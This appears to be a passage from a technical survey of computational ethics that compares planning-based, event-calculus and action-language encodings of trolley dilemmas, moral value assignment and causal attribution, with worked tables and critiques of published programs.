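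The same reduction works for the Asimovian principle. If "the crate is in the maze" is marked as a harm, the plan of doing nothing is impermissible exactly when some plan gets the crate out. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) notes, so both checks are at least that hard.

These complexity classes describe the worst case as models grow. Each trolley plan has only one action, so a program can check it under any of the principles almost instantly.

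Stenseke argues that the rules used in a deontological check are quick to apply only after someone has gathered the knowledge needed to make them hold in general. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) gives a simple example in an experiment with ten artificial situations, where the results of each action ranged from −40 to +40. One program tried every action and then compared all the recorded results each time it had to choose. Another did the same at first but saved the best action in each situation as a rule. Both ended up making the best choices, but the program with rules used a twentieth of the resources.

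Stenseke and Balkenius also cite a 2005 analysis that found that both consequentialist and deontological evaluation take exponential time, which conflicts with the results for plans. The ranking given here therefore applies to Lindner and colleagues' definitions. A deontological theory that had to work out whether an act was wrong, instead of looking up a number, could take much more computation.

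### Finding a permissible plan

A check starts with a finished plan, but a robot usually has to find a plan that both reaches its goal and passes the check, which can be much harder. Checking a plan against the deontological principle takes one pass through its actions. A program can find a permissible plan by deleting the bad actions from the model and searching with the rest, but that search is as hard as ordinary planning. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) makes a similar distinction for plans involving several agents. It analyses how hard it is to determine an agent's responsibility under a given plan, and leaves the search for a plan that avoids responsibility to further study.

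Under do-no-harm, a permissible plan always exists, because the agent can do nothing, but that rarely achieves the goal. Benninger wrote a program that looks for do-no-harm plans that do. It builds on A*, a standard search method that keeps extending whichever partial plan looks cheapest overall. Benninger added a moral penalty to the estimate:

f(n) = g(n) + ω · g_moral(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the partial plan so far, and h(n) estimates the remaining cost. The penalty g_moral(n), weighted by ω, is the largest number of current harms that any one cut-down version of the partial plan would have avoided. The penalty postpones a harmful partial plan without ruling it out, because a later action might still undo the harm. Any plan that reaches the goal must still pass the full do-no-harm check.

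Benninger tested the method on four puzzles based on the Sokoban variant with trains. Some contained a cat, which dies if the player walks onto its square or pushes a crate there. In the first puzzle, the player has to push a crate onto the track and can avoid a crash by pushing it one square further. The second has a cat and an unavoidable crash. In the third, sparing the cat requires a long detour, and the fourth adds an unavoidable crash at the first step.

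Benninger compared ordinary A* with five moral versions, each with and without a standard estimate of the remaining cost, and stopped any run that reached an hour. The table shows the results for ordinary A* and three of the moral versions, all using the estimate. "Full penalty" is the method described above, except that it stops calculating the penalty as soon as it finds one avoidable harm. "Rough penalty" counts every harm present, whether or not the player caused it. "Final check only" uses no penalty and rejects finished plans that fail the check.

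| Puzzle | Actions, ordinary A* | Actions, do-no-harm | Ordinary A* | Full penalty | Rough penalty | Final check only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.006 s | 0.015 s | 0.011 s | 0.010 s |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.001 s | 0.679 s | 0.039 s | 0.040 s |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 s | 0.254 s | 0.213 s | 0.629 s |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | 0.003 s | over an hour | 775 s | 809 s |

The plans from ordinary A* let the train crash in the first puzzle and killed the cat in the other three. Every moral version that finished found a plan without avoidable harm, although sparing the cat took 17 extra actions in the last two puzzles. The two moral versions missing from the table, one with the full penalty but no early stopping and one that reused earlier calculations, did not finish either of those puzzles.

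The third and fourth puzzles need equally long plans, so the unavoidable crash in the fourth explains why the running time rises from less than a second to about 13 minutes. When a state contains no harm, the program can skip the subsets. In the fourth puzzle almost every state contains the crash, and to establish that the player couldn't have prevented it, the program has to check all 4,194,304 subsets of the plan's 22 actions. Computing the full penalty repeats this work for shorter plans along the way. Benninger calculates that even with perfect guidance, the program would need at least 8,388,606 reruns.

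Bad plans are much quicker to check. The program first tries the empty plan, in which no action is taken, and if that would have spared the cat, it can reject the original plan immediately. The version of the program that checks only finished plans could therefore consider 5,619 of them in the fourth puzzle and still come close to the fastest time. The standard estimate of the remaining distance to the goal gave little help because it kept directing the search towards the short route over the cat.

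Benninger ran these four small puzzles in the original Sokoban encoding, where reruns can miss avoidable harm. The program's approval is therefore weaker evidence than the definition suggests.

Krarup and colleagues avoid the subsets by rewriting the planning task so that an ordinary planner can return only permissible plans. For the utilitarian principle, their program tries possible end states from the best downwards until the planner can reach one. If that state doesn't satisfy the original goal, the task has no permissible plan. For do-no-harm, the program adds a marker for each harm. An action that produces the harm switches the marker on, and an action that removes the harm switches it off. The new goal requires that each harm be either absent at the end or unmarked. (*Principles2Plan* (2025) also leaves the search to an ordinary planner, but it expresses its ethical rules as action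 costs.)

The markers work because Krarup and colleagues use a simpler definition of causing harm. A plan causes a harm if the harm is present at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. In their encoding of the switch case, `pull` directly makes `1willdie` true, so pulling is impermissible. In the 2019 encoding, `pull` only moves the lever, and the man's death is an effect of the event `advance`. If the same test were applied to the bystander's actions there, pulling the lever would count as harming nobody.

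## How do event-based logics describe the same dilemma?

The modeller decides whether `pull` kills the man or only moves a lever. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) argue in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* that it should only move the lever. They object that making the death a direct effect of the action makes pulling a lever equivalent to shooting someone in the model. They think an action should change only what the agent changes directly, such as the trolley's route, and a chain of events should lead from there to the death. Event-based logics suit this approach because each event can create the conditions that trigger the next.

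### What lasts and what happens next

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced one such logic, the event calculus, in 1986. It describes the world with fluents, which are properties that can become true or false over time. Unlike the values of the planning variable `tram`, fluents are independent of one another, so "the train is on the main track" and "the train is on the side track" can both be true unless a rule prevents it.

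In 2015 Berreby and colleagues adapted the event calculus for answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver computes the consistent sets of conclusions that follow from given rules. Each of these sets is an answer set. Their version counts time in whole steps from 0, and three of its rules do most of the work:

```
Holds(P, T+1) <- Initiates(E, P, T)

Holds(P, T+1) <- Holds(P, T), not Clipped(P, T), not NonInertial(P)

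Occurs(E, T)  <- Possible(E, T), not Overtaken(E, T), Automatic(E)
```

The first rule makes a fluent P hold at the next time point if an event E makes it true at time T. Under the second rule, a fluent that holds now also holds at the next time point, unless an event ends ("clips") it or the modeller has declared it non-inertial, so that it lasts only one step. The word `not` means that the program can't derive the statement that follows, so the modeller doesn't have to list everything an event leaves unchanged.

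The third rule covers automatic events, Berreby and colleagues' term for exogenous events. An automatic event is possible when all its preconditions hold, and it then happens by itself unless another possible event has priority over it. Actions also need the agent to perform them. Events have no fixed times in this model, unlike in Lindner and colleagues' planning task, which includes a timetable.

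### The trolley on numbered sections of track

Here is the trolley model in words:

```
start      the train is on main section 0
           group 1 (five people) is on main section 4
           group 2 (one person) is on side section 3
           group 3 (the onlooker) is on the bridge
           every group is alive

switch     possible if the train is on main section 0
             the train leaves main section 0
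             the train is on side section 0

push       possible if the onlooker is on the bridge
             the onlooker is on main section 2

run        automatic if the train is on a section
             the train is on the next section of that track

crash      automatic if the train and a group share a section
             the group is no longer alive
             the train is no longer on that section

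priority   crash over run
one step   the train's position
```

The event `run` puts the train on the next section. It doesn't need to remove the train from the previous one, because the train's position lasts for only one step. Berreby and colleagues chose the section numbers arbitrarily, but the numbers also determine the timing, because the train covers one section per step. If nobody interfered, it would reach the five people at time 4.

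Here the switch is possible only until the train leaves main section 0, whereas in the planning task the bystander could pull the lever at any time, though a late pull was useless.

In the model, a human body stops a train only because one line gives `crash` priority over `run`. When the train reaches a section with someone on it, both events are possible. The crash happens first and ends the train's position, so `run` has nothing to move. Without this line, the train would hit the onlooker at time 2, keep moving and kill the five at time 4. Weight has no effect, so a child on the track would stop the train just as a heavy man would.

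The model also has no event that ends the fluent "the onlooker is on the bridge". The action `push` puts the onlooker on the track, so from time 1 the onlooker is in both places. This causes no problem in a story with one push.

Both actions are available in the same world, and a rule requires the solver to choose exactly one of them at time 0. Each choice produces its own answer set. A second rule discards any answer set in which the chosen action is impermissible. If the ethical part is the doctrine of double effect, only the answer set with the switch remains.

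In this encoding, the bystander cannot choose to do nothing. If the numbers of people on the two tracks were reversed, both the switch and the push would be impermissible, and the solver would find no answer set, although a person would expect the answer to be to do nothing.

### A train in two places

Berreby and colleagues printed the solver's output for both actions. The table gives the trace for the switch.

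| Time | Where the train is | What happens | What loses to a priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | main 0 | `switch`; `run` from main 0 | |
| 1 | side 0 and main 1 | `run` from side 0 | `run` from main 1 |
| 2 | side 1 | `run` from side 1 | |
| 3 | side 2 | `run` from side 2 | |
| 4 | side 3 | `crash` into group 2 | `run` from side 3 |

At time 0 the bystander throws the switch, which puts the train on the side track. But the train is on main section 0 at that moment, which is the only condition for `run`, so `run` happens too and puts the train on main section 1. At time 1 the train is therefore on both tracks. The movement along the side track then takes priority, and the train is no longer on the main track after that one step.

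The printed rules don't explain why movement on the side track takes priority. They only rank `crash` over `run`, which doesn't help at time 1 because the train hasn't reached anybody. The program probably had another rule that put movement on the side track first. The listing has other small slips, including a fluent called `trainOn` that appears nowhere else, so it can't be exactly the program that produced the trace. Without a rule favoring the side track, the train would go down both tracks and kill all six people at time 4. The program would still permit throwing the switch, because the act isn't bad in itself and the other double-effect rules apply only to acts with both good and bad effects. The expected verdict is therefore poor evidence that the program models the events correctly.

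The planning task avoids this fault by applying the agent's action first and letting the events respond to the result. In the event calculus, `switch` and `run` both respond to the world at time 0. Giving `switch` priority over `run` to fix this would cause a new problem under the 2015 rules, which count an action as possible whenever its preconditions hold, even if the agent doesn't perform it. If the bystander pushed the onlooker, the unused `switch` would still block `run` at time 0. The train's position would then lapse, so the train would disappear from the model.

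This problem does not arise in the trace for the push, because pushing a person and moving a train change different fluents. The train reaches main section 1 at time 1 and main section 2 at time 2, where it hits the onlooker and stops.

### From two parts to four modules

The 2015 program had a factual part and an ethical part. Two years later Berreby and colleagues divided each of them in two:

- The action model takes the actions performed and works out an event trace, which lists the events that occur and the fluents that hold at each time.
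- The causal model takes the event trace and works out which events and fluents led to which others.
- The model of the good rates events as good or bad.
- The model of the right takes the causal links, together with the ratings if its principle needs them, and marks each action as permissible or impermissible.

A rule against causing death, for example, needs the causal links but no ratings, while a utilitarian principle needs both. The rules that move events forward stay the same, but a researcher can replace any other part, even the definition of a cause.

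The 2017 version also labels every occurrence with the simulation it belongs to. In the 2015 version, the switch and the push had separate answer sets, and a rule inside one answer set can't refer to another. Labels let several simulations share an answer set, so a rule can compare their outcomes. Berreby and colleagues demonstrate this with a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a disease. The program runs a separate simulation of each treatment on 100 patients, then applies eight ethical principles to the results.

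The event rules printed in 2017 leave out priorities. The medical case doesn't need them, but the trolley model does, because without them a crash wouldn't stop the train. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) restored them. In the 2018 rules, an action counts as possible only if the agent performs it, so giving `switch` priority over `run` would now work. The train would go straight to the side track if the bystander threw the switch, and would run on as usual otherwise.

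The 2018 version also allows plans of several actions and treats omissions as events. An omission occurs when the agent could perform an action but doesn't. Each omission corresponds to one action, so a bystander who stands still omits both throwing the switch and pushing the onlooker. The planning task records only ε in both cases.

The group later called its design ACE, for "action, causality, ethics". *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) presents it with an action model that allows several agents and simultaneous events. ACE has three layers because it combines the theories of the good and the right in the ethical layer. Bourgne's talk *Éthique et causalité* (2023) used the trolley cases to explain the middle, causal layer. This layer must determine that the man's death leads to the rescues in the footbridge case but not in the switch case, so that the ethical layer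 can apply a rule about means and ends.

In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also formalised the doctrine of double effect, using a version of the event calculus that can represent beliefs and obligations as well. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, grant that this formalisation is as general as their own 2015 model, but object that its verdicts depend on what the system can prove. Because its language can't express this, they argue, an agent can't reason about the verdicts themselves.

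The Paris group doesn't always use a timeline. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that morally evaluates lies and other statements using causal rules without loops instead of the event calculus. Given a set of facts and a decision, these rules yield exactly one set of consequences. The program runs them on the speaker's beliefs to get the expected consequences and on the true facts to get the real ones.

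### Several events at once

The action language of Sarmiento and colleagues is a later version of ACE's bottom layer. Its central rule is:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ▷ Eₜ

Here Sₜ is the state at time t, Eₜ is the set of all events that occur at that time, and ▷ stands for updating the state with their effects. Because Eₜ is a set, any number of actions and exogenous events can occur at the same time.

The running example is a village that takes its drinking water from a river below a lake. Two factories send wastewater into the lake, one making connected speakers and the other life-saving medicines. The medicine factory normally cleans its wastewater, but its treatment plant has broken down. The village's own plant can't treat water once pollution reaches a threshold.

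Suppose both factories start production at time 0. At time 1 both have wastewater, which triggers the event of discharging it into the lake. At time 2 the pollution is too high, so the village's plant fails, and from time 3 the village has no water. The wastewater is still there at time 2, so the discharge happens again, but it changes nothing because the pollution fluent is already true.

The language records such events. It distinguishes the effects an event is supposed to have from its actual effects, which are only those that changed something. Under Lindner and colleagues' rules, an event that would change nothing doesn't happen. That is simpler, but it removes information that someone investigating the village's water supply might want.

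Sarmiento and colleagues also separate an event's preconditions, which make it possible, from its triggering conditions, which make it happen. For an exogenous event the two are the same, so the plant fails once the pollution is too high. For an action they differ, because a working lever can be pulled, but that doesn't make anyone pull it. The triggering conditions of an action also include the agent's will to act, or manipulation by someone else. Sarmiento and colleagues keep the two apart because the difference could matter when tracing causes.

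Two simultaneous events interfere if one would make a fluent true and the other would make it false, and the modeller can then give one of them priority. Only an event that occurs can override another, so an unused switch can't stop the train. But this definition of interference would miss the fault in the 2015 trolley model, because "on side section 0" and "on main section 1" are different fluents and neither is the negation of the other. The modeller would have to notice that a train can't be in both places and write that into the effects or the priorities.

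The modeller would also have to rewrite `run`. All fluents in this language persist, so the train would stay on every section it had visited unless `run` explicitly removed it. For implementation reasons, Sarmiento and colleagues also left out conditional effects, which `pull` and `advance` rely on in the planning task. Bourgne's 2023 slides restore them.

### Between PDDL and PDDL+

Sarmiento and colleagues based their language on PDDL because it is mature, widely used and designed for exchanging problems between programs. Their language falls between two versions of PDDL. The basic, deterministic part of PDDL doesn't allow simultaneous events, so two factories can't start production together. PDDL+, Fox and Long's extension, allows both simultaneous and exogenous events, but it also has actions that take time to complete. Sarmiento and colleagues wanted to keep time in separate steps and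 every action instantaneous, so they took only simultaneous and exogenous events from PDDL+.

Part of their case for these additions comes from work in the situation calculus, another logic of actions and fluents. In this calculus, a situation is a history, the sequence of actions performed since an initial situation S₀. The expression do(switch, S₀) stands for the history in which the bystander throws the switch, and do(push, S₀) for the one in which the bystander pushes the onlooker. Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s. Each fluent has a successor state axiom, under which the fluent holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it already held and the action didn't make it false. These axioms solve the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala,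 Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) extends the method to duties. In its example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to get it locked, and the obligation lasts until something explicitly ends it.

Histories are expressions in the language, so a single formula can compare two courses of action. Berreby and colleagues needed simulation labels to do this. But every change has to come from a named action, which makes a runaway trolley awkward to describe. Batusov and Soutchanski, who defined causes in the situation calculus in 2018, wrote that faithful models of the philosophers' standard examples need time, simultaneous actions and "natural actions", which happen without an agent. Sarmiento and colleagues quote this passage and present their language as a response to it.

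Neither their language nor the 2015 event calculus includes a goal. Berreby and colleagues treat intending a bad event as equivalent to using it as a means, and their 2017 version lets the modeller state an action's aim separately. Sarmiento and colleagues' program takes a list of timed actions and computes their consequences, although they say it could be turned into a planner with little work.

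| | Planning task (Lindner and colleagues) | Event calculus (Berreby and colleagues, 2015) | Action language (Sarmiento and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Numbered steps, with a timetable for events | Numbered time points, with no dates for events | Numbered time points, with dates for actions only |
| Concurrency | One action per step, then all the events due, which respond to its result | One action at time 0, alongside at most one automatic event per time point | Any number of actions and events together, with priorities for conflicts |
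| Triggering of events | The event's time has come, its precondition holds and it would change something | All its preconditions hold and no possible event has priority | Its triggering conditions hold and no event that occurs has priority |
| Goals | Facts that the plan must make true by the end | None, though the 2017 version can state an action's aim | None |

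## Where do the moral values in the model come from?

In any formalism, the designer has to say which facts and actions are good or bad and, for some principles, how good or bad they are. Lindner and colleagues have the designer enter a number for each fact and action. In Berreby and colleagues' 2017 framework, the program calculates the numbers from more general statements about rights or values.

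### Entering the numbers directly

Lindner and colleagues allow any real number as a moral value because applying the utilitarian principle requires comparing degrees of good and bad. In the switch case, one variable stands for all five people on the main track. If the designer could use only −1, 0 and 1, their deaths would count as −1, the same as the death of the one man. Pulling the lever and doing nothing would both total 0, so a utilitarian program would wrongly permit either.

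Once degrees are available, their exact values matter less than their order. Suppose the one man's survival and death count as a and −a, and those of the five as b and −b. Pulling the lever then totals b − a, and doing nothing totals a − b, so pulling is better whenever b is greater than a. The designer could enter 2 or 500 instead of 5 and get the same utilitarian verdict. But the program cannot check the number, because the model doesn't record how many people the variable `men` stands for.

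Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, also start from a ready-made utility function. They set aside the question of where it comes from, noting only that learning one may be very hard for a program.

### Calculating them from rights and values

Berreby and colleagues offer two ways to decide whether an event is good or bad. The designer can name a value, such as helpfulness. Events that display the value are then good, events that display its opposite are bad, and all others are neutral. Or the designer can name a right, such as the right to life. An event that involves people is then bad if it violates the right and good if it doesn't.

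The program then works out how good or bad the event is. For each right or value, it multiplies three numbers:

people affected × weight of their group × weight of the right or value

The model scores an action by adding up the good results and subtracting the bad ones across all the events the action leads to.

The designer still enters the weights, and these can be as contentious as any number in a utility function. Berreby and colleagues suggest that saving children might count for more than saving adults. If an adult has a weight of 1 and a child 6, a program choosing between five adults and one child will save the child. The researchers call the choice of weights "nontrivial" and present their formula as one of many possibilities. A fuller version might make autonomy matter more for adults and safety more for children, or include animals and the environment.

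A general statement covers many cases, which is an advantage over direct entry. Once the designer has said that killing violates the right to life, the program can rate every killing in every story. But a general rule can also have unintended results. Suppose a burglary has three victims, and the right to property has a weight of 2 and the right to life a weight of 10. The burglary violates the victims' right to property, which counts as −6 (3 × −2), but doesn't violate their right to life, which counts as +30 (3 × 10). The program would rate the burglary at +24.

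### Three treatments for one disease

Berreby and colleagues' case of the doctor with three experimental treatments shows how much the choice between values and rights can matter. In each simulation, some of the 100 patients are cured, some die and the rest stay as they were.

In one version, the doctor's only value is helpfulness. Curing a patient is helpful, killing one is the opposite, and leaving one unchanged is neither. In the other version, the doctor considers only the right to life. Killing a patient violates that right, and the other two outcomes don't. All the weights are 1.

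| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total by helpfulness | Total by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

The second scoring reverses the order of the actions. Act utilitarianism permits only the action with the highest total, which is Gamma under the first scoring and Alpha under the second. Berreby and colleagues print the helpfulness totals but not the right-to-life totals, which follow from their rules.

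The next table combines the verdicts of their eight principles on both versions.

| Principle | Forbids an action if | Permitted by helpfulness | Permitted by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely detrimental actions | it has bad consequences and no good ones | all three | all three |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another action's worst | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits and costs | its total is below zero | Beta, Gamma | all three |
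| Act utilitarianism | another action has a higher total | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | the actions under the same rule total less than zero | all three | all three |
| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | none | none |
| Kant's end in itself | it affects people in a way that isn't its aim | none | none |
| Double effect | the act is bad in itself, a bad effect leads to a good one, or the total is below zero | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

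All 48 verdicts follow from the rules once one slip in the printed code is corrected. The last part of the double-effect rule refers to the principle of benefits and costs by a name that appears nowhere else. As printed, that part would never apply, and Alpha would pass under both scorings.

Gamma fails double effect under both scorings because 30 of its 50 cures depend on organs from the 30 patients who die. The code therefore lists 20 cures as effects of the treatment and the other 30 as effects of the deaths.

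The rule-utilitarian result depends on another choice by the designer, who put all three treatments under a single rule about giving uncertain cures. Their helpfulness totals add up to 20, so all three are permissible, including Alpha, which kills more people than it cures. If Alpha had its own rule, its total would be −5 and it would be impermissible. The model's version of Kant's principle is stricter than it looks. It would also forbid a treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged, because leaving that patient unchanged is an event that involves a person and isn't the doctor's aim.

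The right-to-life scoring ignores whether a treatment works. Each survivor counts as +1 and each death as −1, so the total for 100 patients is 100 minus twice the number of deaths. A sugar pill that left all 100 patients unchanged would score 100 and beat all three treatments. By helpfulness it would score 0, which is better than Alpha and worse than the other two. A drug that cured nobody and killed 49 patients would score 2 by the right to life and pass the test of benefits and costs.

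A doctor's first duty not to kill could justify ranking Alpha first, since it kills the fewest patients, but it doesn't require counting unchanged patients as good. In 2015, Berreby and colleagues treated an event as indifferent if it neither granted nor violated a right. With survivors scored at 0, the totals would be −20, −25 and −30. Alpha would still come first, but all three treatments would fail the test of benefits and harms.

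The 2017 framework can also combine rights and values. If helpfulness and the right to life each have a weight of 1, Alpha and Beta each total 55 and Gamma totals 60, so Gamma is best. If the weight of the right to life rises above 1.25, Alpha is best. No pair of positive weights makes Beta best.

### Thresholds in place of totals

In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) have each agent set a minimum level for each value and rate every fact on each value. A fact is acceptable only if it reaches the minimum on all of them, so a high rating on one value can't make up for falling short on another, as it could if the ratings were added up. For example, someone who cares little about the taste of coffee sets a low minimum and will drink any cup, while someone who cares a lot will refuse a bad one.

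This method can select Beta. Suppose the doctor rates the treatments on safety by the number of survivors (80, 75 and 70) and on helpfulness by the number of cures (15, 30 and 50). With minimums of 72 survivors and 25 cures, Alpha cures too few patients and Gamma kills too many, so only Beta is acceptable. The doctor doesn't have to say how many cures are worth a death, but must choose the two minimums, and small changes to them can change the answer.

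In Wyner and colleagues' planner, an agent can't take an action that makes an unacceptable fact true, though the basic version allows unacceptable facts that were already true. Krarup and colleagues later encoded the switch case so that the five are doomed from the start. In that encoding, the rule would forbid the bystander to pull the lever, because pulling it makes it true that the one man will die. The rule would permit the bystander to refrain, because refraining adds no harm. The number of people on each track would make no difference.

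### Where zero lies

The choice of which outcomes count as zero affects principles that depend on whether a value is positive or negative, but not principles that only compare outcomes. In the switch case, Lindner and colleagues give survival a positive number and death a negative one. Another designer might reasonably give survival 0, on the view that staying alive is no improvement for people already alive, and keep −1 and −5 for the deaths. Pulling the lever then totals −1 and doing nothing totals −5, so pulling is still better under the utilitarian principle.

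Under the double-effect principle, whether pulling the lever is permissible depends on the value assigned to survival. Two of the principle's conditions require that the goal include something with a positive value and that the final state total more than zero. If survival is set at 0, the goal of keeping the five alive has no positive value, and the total for pulling the lever is −1. Pulling it therefore fails both conditions, even though the trolley, the people and the bystander's aim stay the same.

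The utilitarian ranking stays the same if the designer adds the same amount to all the values of one variable. Each variable has exactly one value in every state, so the total for every state changes by that amount. Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive factor doesn't affect the order either. Similarly, the warmer of two days has the higher temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the same day can be above zero in Fahrenheit and below zero in Celsius.

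A designer could also score death as 0 and survival as 1 for the one person and 5 for the five. The table gives the totals and the verdicts on pulling the lever under all three scorings.

| Survival (one man, five people) | Death (one man, five people) | Total if pulled | Total if not | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | −1, −5 | 4 | −4 | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
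| 0, 0 | −1, −5 | −1 | −5 | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| 1, 5 | 0, 0 | 5 | 1 | permissible | permissible | permissible |

In the last row, no fact has a negative value, so the program finds no harm. The do-no-harm principle would therefore also permit pushing the man off the footbridge. The double-effect principle would still forbid it, but only because the action `push` has a value of −1. The man's death would no longer count as a harm, so the program would not check whether it was a means to saving the five.

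One way to make the double-effect principle less sensitive is to compare acting with not acting. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version of the trolley problem, two people are on the main track and one is on the side track. They score each death as −1 and everything else as 0, yet their program classifies throwing the switch as permissible because they count the removal of something bad as a good effect, both when they add up the benefits and when they check what the agent intends. Throwing the switch prevents two deaths and causes one, so the net gain is 1 at any time after the trolley has passed, above their threshold of 0.5.

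Their printed formula gives an action credit for ending bad facts, but nobody is dead yet when the bystander throws the switch. The formula therefore makes sense only as a comparison between two runs, one with the action and one without, and they do simulate each story both ways. The same comparison would fix the second row of the table. Pulling the lever leads to −1 and doing nothing to −5, so pulling is better by 4 wherever the designer puts zero. The condition on the goal would need a similar change, to require that the five being alive is better than their being dead.

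LIP6's *Qualification et quantification du Bien et du Mal*, the description of a doctoral project under Bourgne in Paris, lists bipolar scales among its keywords. These scales run from bad to good through a neutral point, so the designer has to specify where that point is.

### Can an act be bad in itself?

Lindner and colleagues assume that pushing someone is inherently bad and give it a value of −1. Berreby and colleagues (2015) agree that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong, but hold that pushing, unlike stealing or lying, is not wrong in itself.

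Their program rates an event as undesirable if one of its direct effects violates a right. The push only moves the onlooker from the bridge to the track, and the crash causes the death. Pushing therefore passes the double-effect condition on the act itself, but is still rejected because the onlooker's death helps to save the five. In Lindner and colleagues' model, it fails on both grounds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program also doesn't treat pushing as forbidden in itself, and rejects it only because the death is a means.

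Part of this disagreement is about where the act ends. In Lindner and colleagues' encoding, the direct effect of `push` is that the man is dead on the track. Under Berreby and colleagues' own rule, `push` would also be undesirable in that encoding, because there it directly violates the right to life.

The rest of the disagreement concerns harmless pushes. Suppose a man is standing on the track and the bystander can push him clear of the trolley. If pushing people has a value of −1, both the deontological and the double-effect principles forbid the rescue. Giving −1 only to pushing people off bridges would avoid this, but the difference between the two pushes is what happens to the person afterwards, so a number meant to describe the act itself would instead describe its consequences. Berreby and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument here, at least for pushing.

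Lying is a stronger example of an act that is bad in itself. If a robot tells a lie that nobody discovers and that harms nobody, a program that rates only consequences will not rate the lie as bad. Wyner and colleagues deliberately attach values to facts and not to the step from one state to the next, so a designer who objected to lying would have to add a fact such as "the robot has lied" and give it a low rating. The 2017 framework of Berreby and colleagues handles this more directly by allowing an act itself to display a value or its opposite. The designer can declare that lying displays the opposite of honesty, which makes any lie that involves people bad regardless of its consequences.

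The verdict can depend on whether the designer assigns a moral value to an act or to a fact. For example, Hal is a diabetic who could use his neighbour's insulin without permission. If the designer gives the act of taking it a value of −1, a deontological program forbids it, even if Hal will otherwise die. If the designer instead assigns the −1 to the fact that the neighbour's insulin is gone, the deontological program permits taking it, because it evaluates only acts. A utilitarian program ignores the −1 in the first model and weighs it against the value of Hal's life in the second.

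### Should the values of acts and effects agree?

Lindner and colleagues let the designer choose the values of acts and the values of their effects independently. An act can have a value of 0 even if its only effect is a death, or −1 even if all its effects are good. Krarup and colleagues keep this freedom. The alternative is a consistency rule, for example that an act must be bad if any of its effects is bad.

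Such a rule would catch some mistakes. If the designer entered 0 for `push` on the footbridge, a deontological program would permit an action that directly causes a man's death. The rule would let the program reject or correct the entry. The designer would also have fewer numbers to choose, since the values of many acts would follow from those of their effects.

People may also expect such a connection. Krarup and colleagues suggest that the deontological group in their experiment inferred that pushing someone is inherently bad. If `push` had a value of 0, the robot would have permitted the push.

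Lindner and colleagues argue against a consistency rule that would make an act's value follow from its effects, because in deontology acts are good or bad regardless of their effects. The rule would turn the deontological principle into another way of judging consequences. It would also defeat the purpose of the double-effect principle. A surgeon's cut wounds the patient, so the rule would make the cut bad in itself, and the principle would forbid the operation regardless of its benefits.

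The rule would also give different results for two encodings of the same story. In the 2019 encoding of the switch case, pulling only moves the lever, so it could keep its value of 0. In Krarup and colleagues' encoding, pulling directly dooms the one man, so the rule would make it bad in itself and a deontological program would forbid it.

A milder rule would require an act to be bad only if all its effects are bad. This gives the expected results in the trolley cases. The only effect of `push` is the man's death, so pushing is bad. In Krarup and colleagues' encoding, `pull` also saves the five, so its value can stay at 0. The surgeon's cut is acceptable too, if the model gives it a good or neutral direct effect. But a designer could bypass the milder rule by accident. If the designer added that the man's hat falls off when the bystander pushes him, `push` would have a neutral effect and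 the rule would no longer apply.

Neither rule would determine the value of a harmless lie, because both specify only when an act must be bad, not when it must be acceptable. The designer would still have to decide whether to enter a negative number for lying. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the designer whether to require consistency, and point out that a designer may sometimes have good reason not to.

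## How does the model show what an agent caused or prevented?

Once every fact in a model has a moral value, the program still needs a method for determining which facts to attribute to the agent. The simplest method is to compare the first state with the last and attribute every difference to the agent's actions. Sarmiento and colleagues reject this method because it gives the wrong result in cases such as one where a gunman kills the man on the side track before the bystander diverts the trolley onto it. The man is alive in the first state and dead in the last, so his death is wrongly attributed to the bystander.

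The comparison goes wrong whenever other people or events can change the same facts. Researchers have used three other methods: following chains of effects through the model, rerunning it without the action, and looking for sets of conditions that were enough to bring about the outcome.

### Following the chain

In their 2015 program, Berreby and colleagues link events and fluents with three main rules:

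1. An event leads to a fluent if the fluent is one of its effects and holds afterwards.
2. A fluent leads to an event if the event needs it and occurs while it holds.
3. If one thing leads to a second, and the second leads to a third, then the first also leads to the third.

The third rule joins the links into chains. On the footbridge, the push leads to the onlooker being on the track, which leads to the crash, which leads to the onlooker's death.

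The method also handles a story that philosophers use to test theories of causation. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw another rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, but the causal chain runs from her throw to the broken bottle and doesn't include Billy, because he never threw.

The rules do worse when the second factor also takes effect, because the first rule doesn't check whether an event changed anything. In the 2015 trolley model, a crash can occur, with the victim's death as its effect, even if the victim is already dead. If the trolley hits a man the gunman has already shot dead, the rules count both the crash and the bystander's switch as causes of his death. Comparing the first and last states leads to the same mistake.

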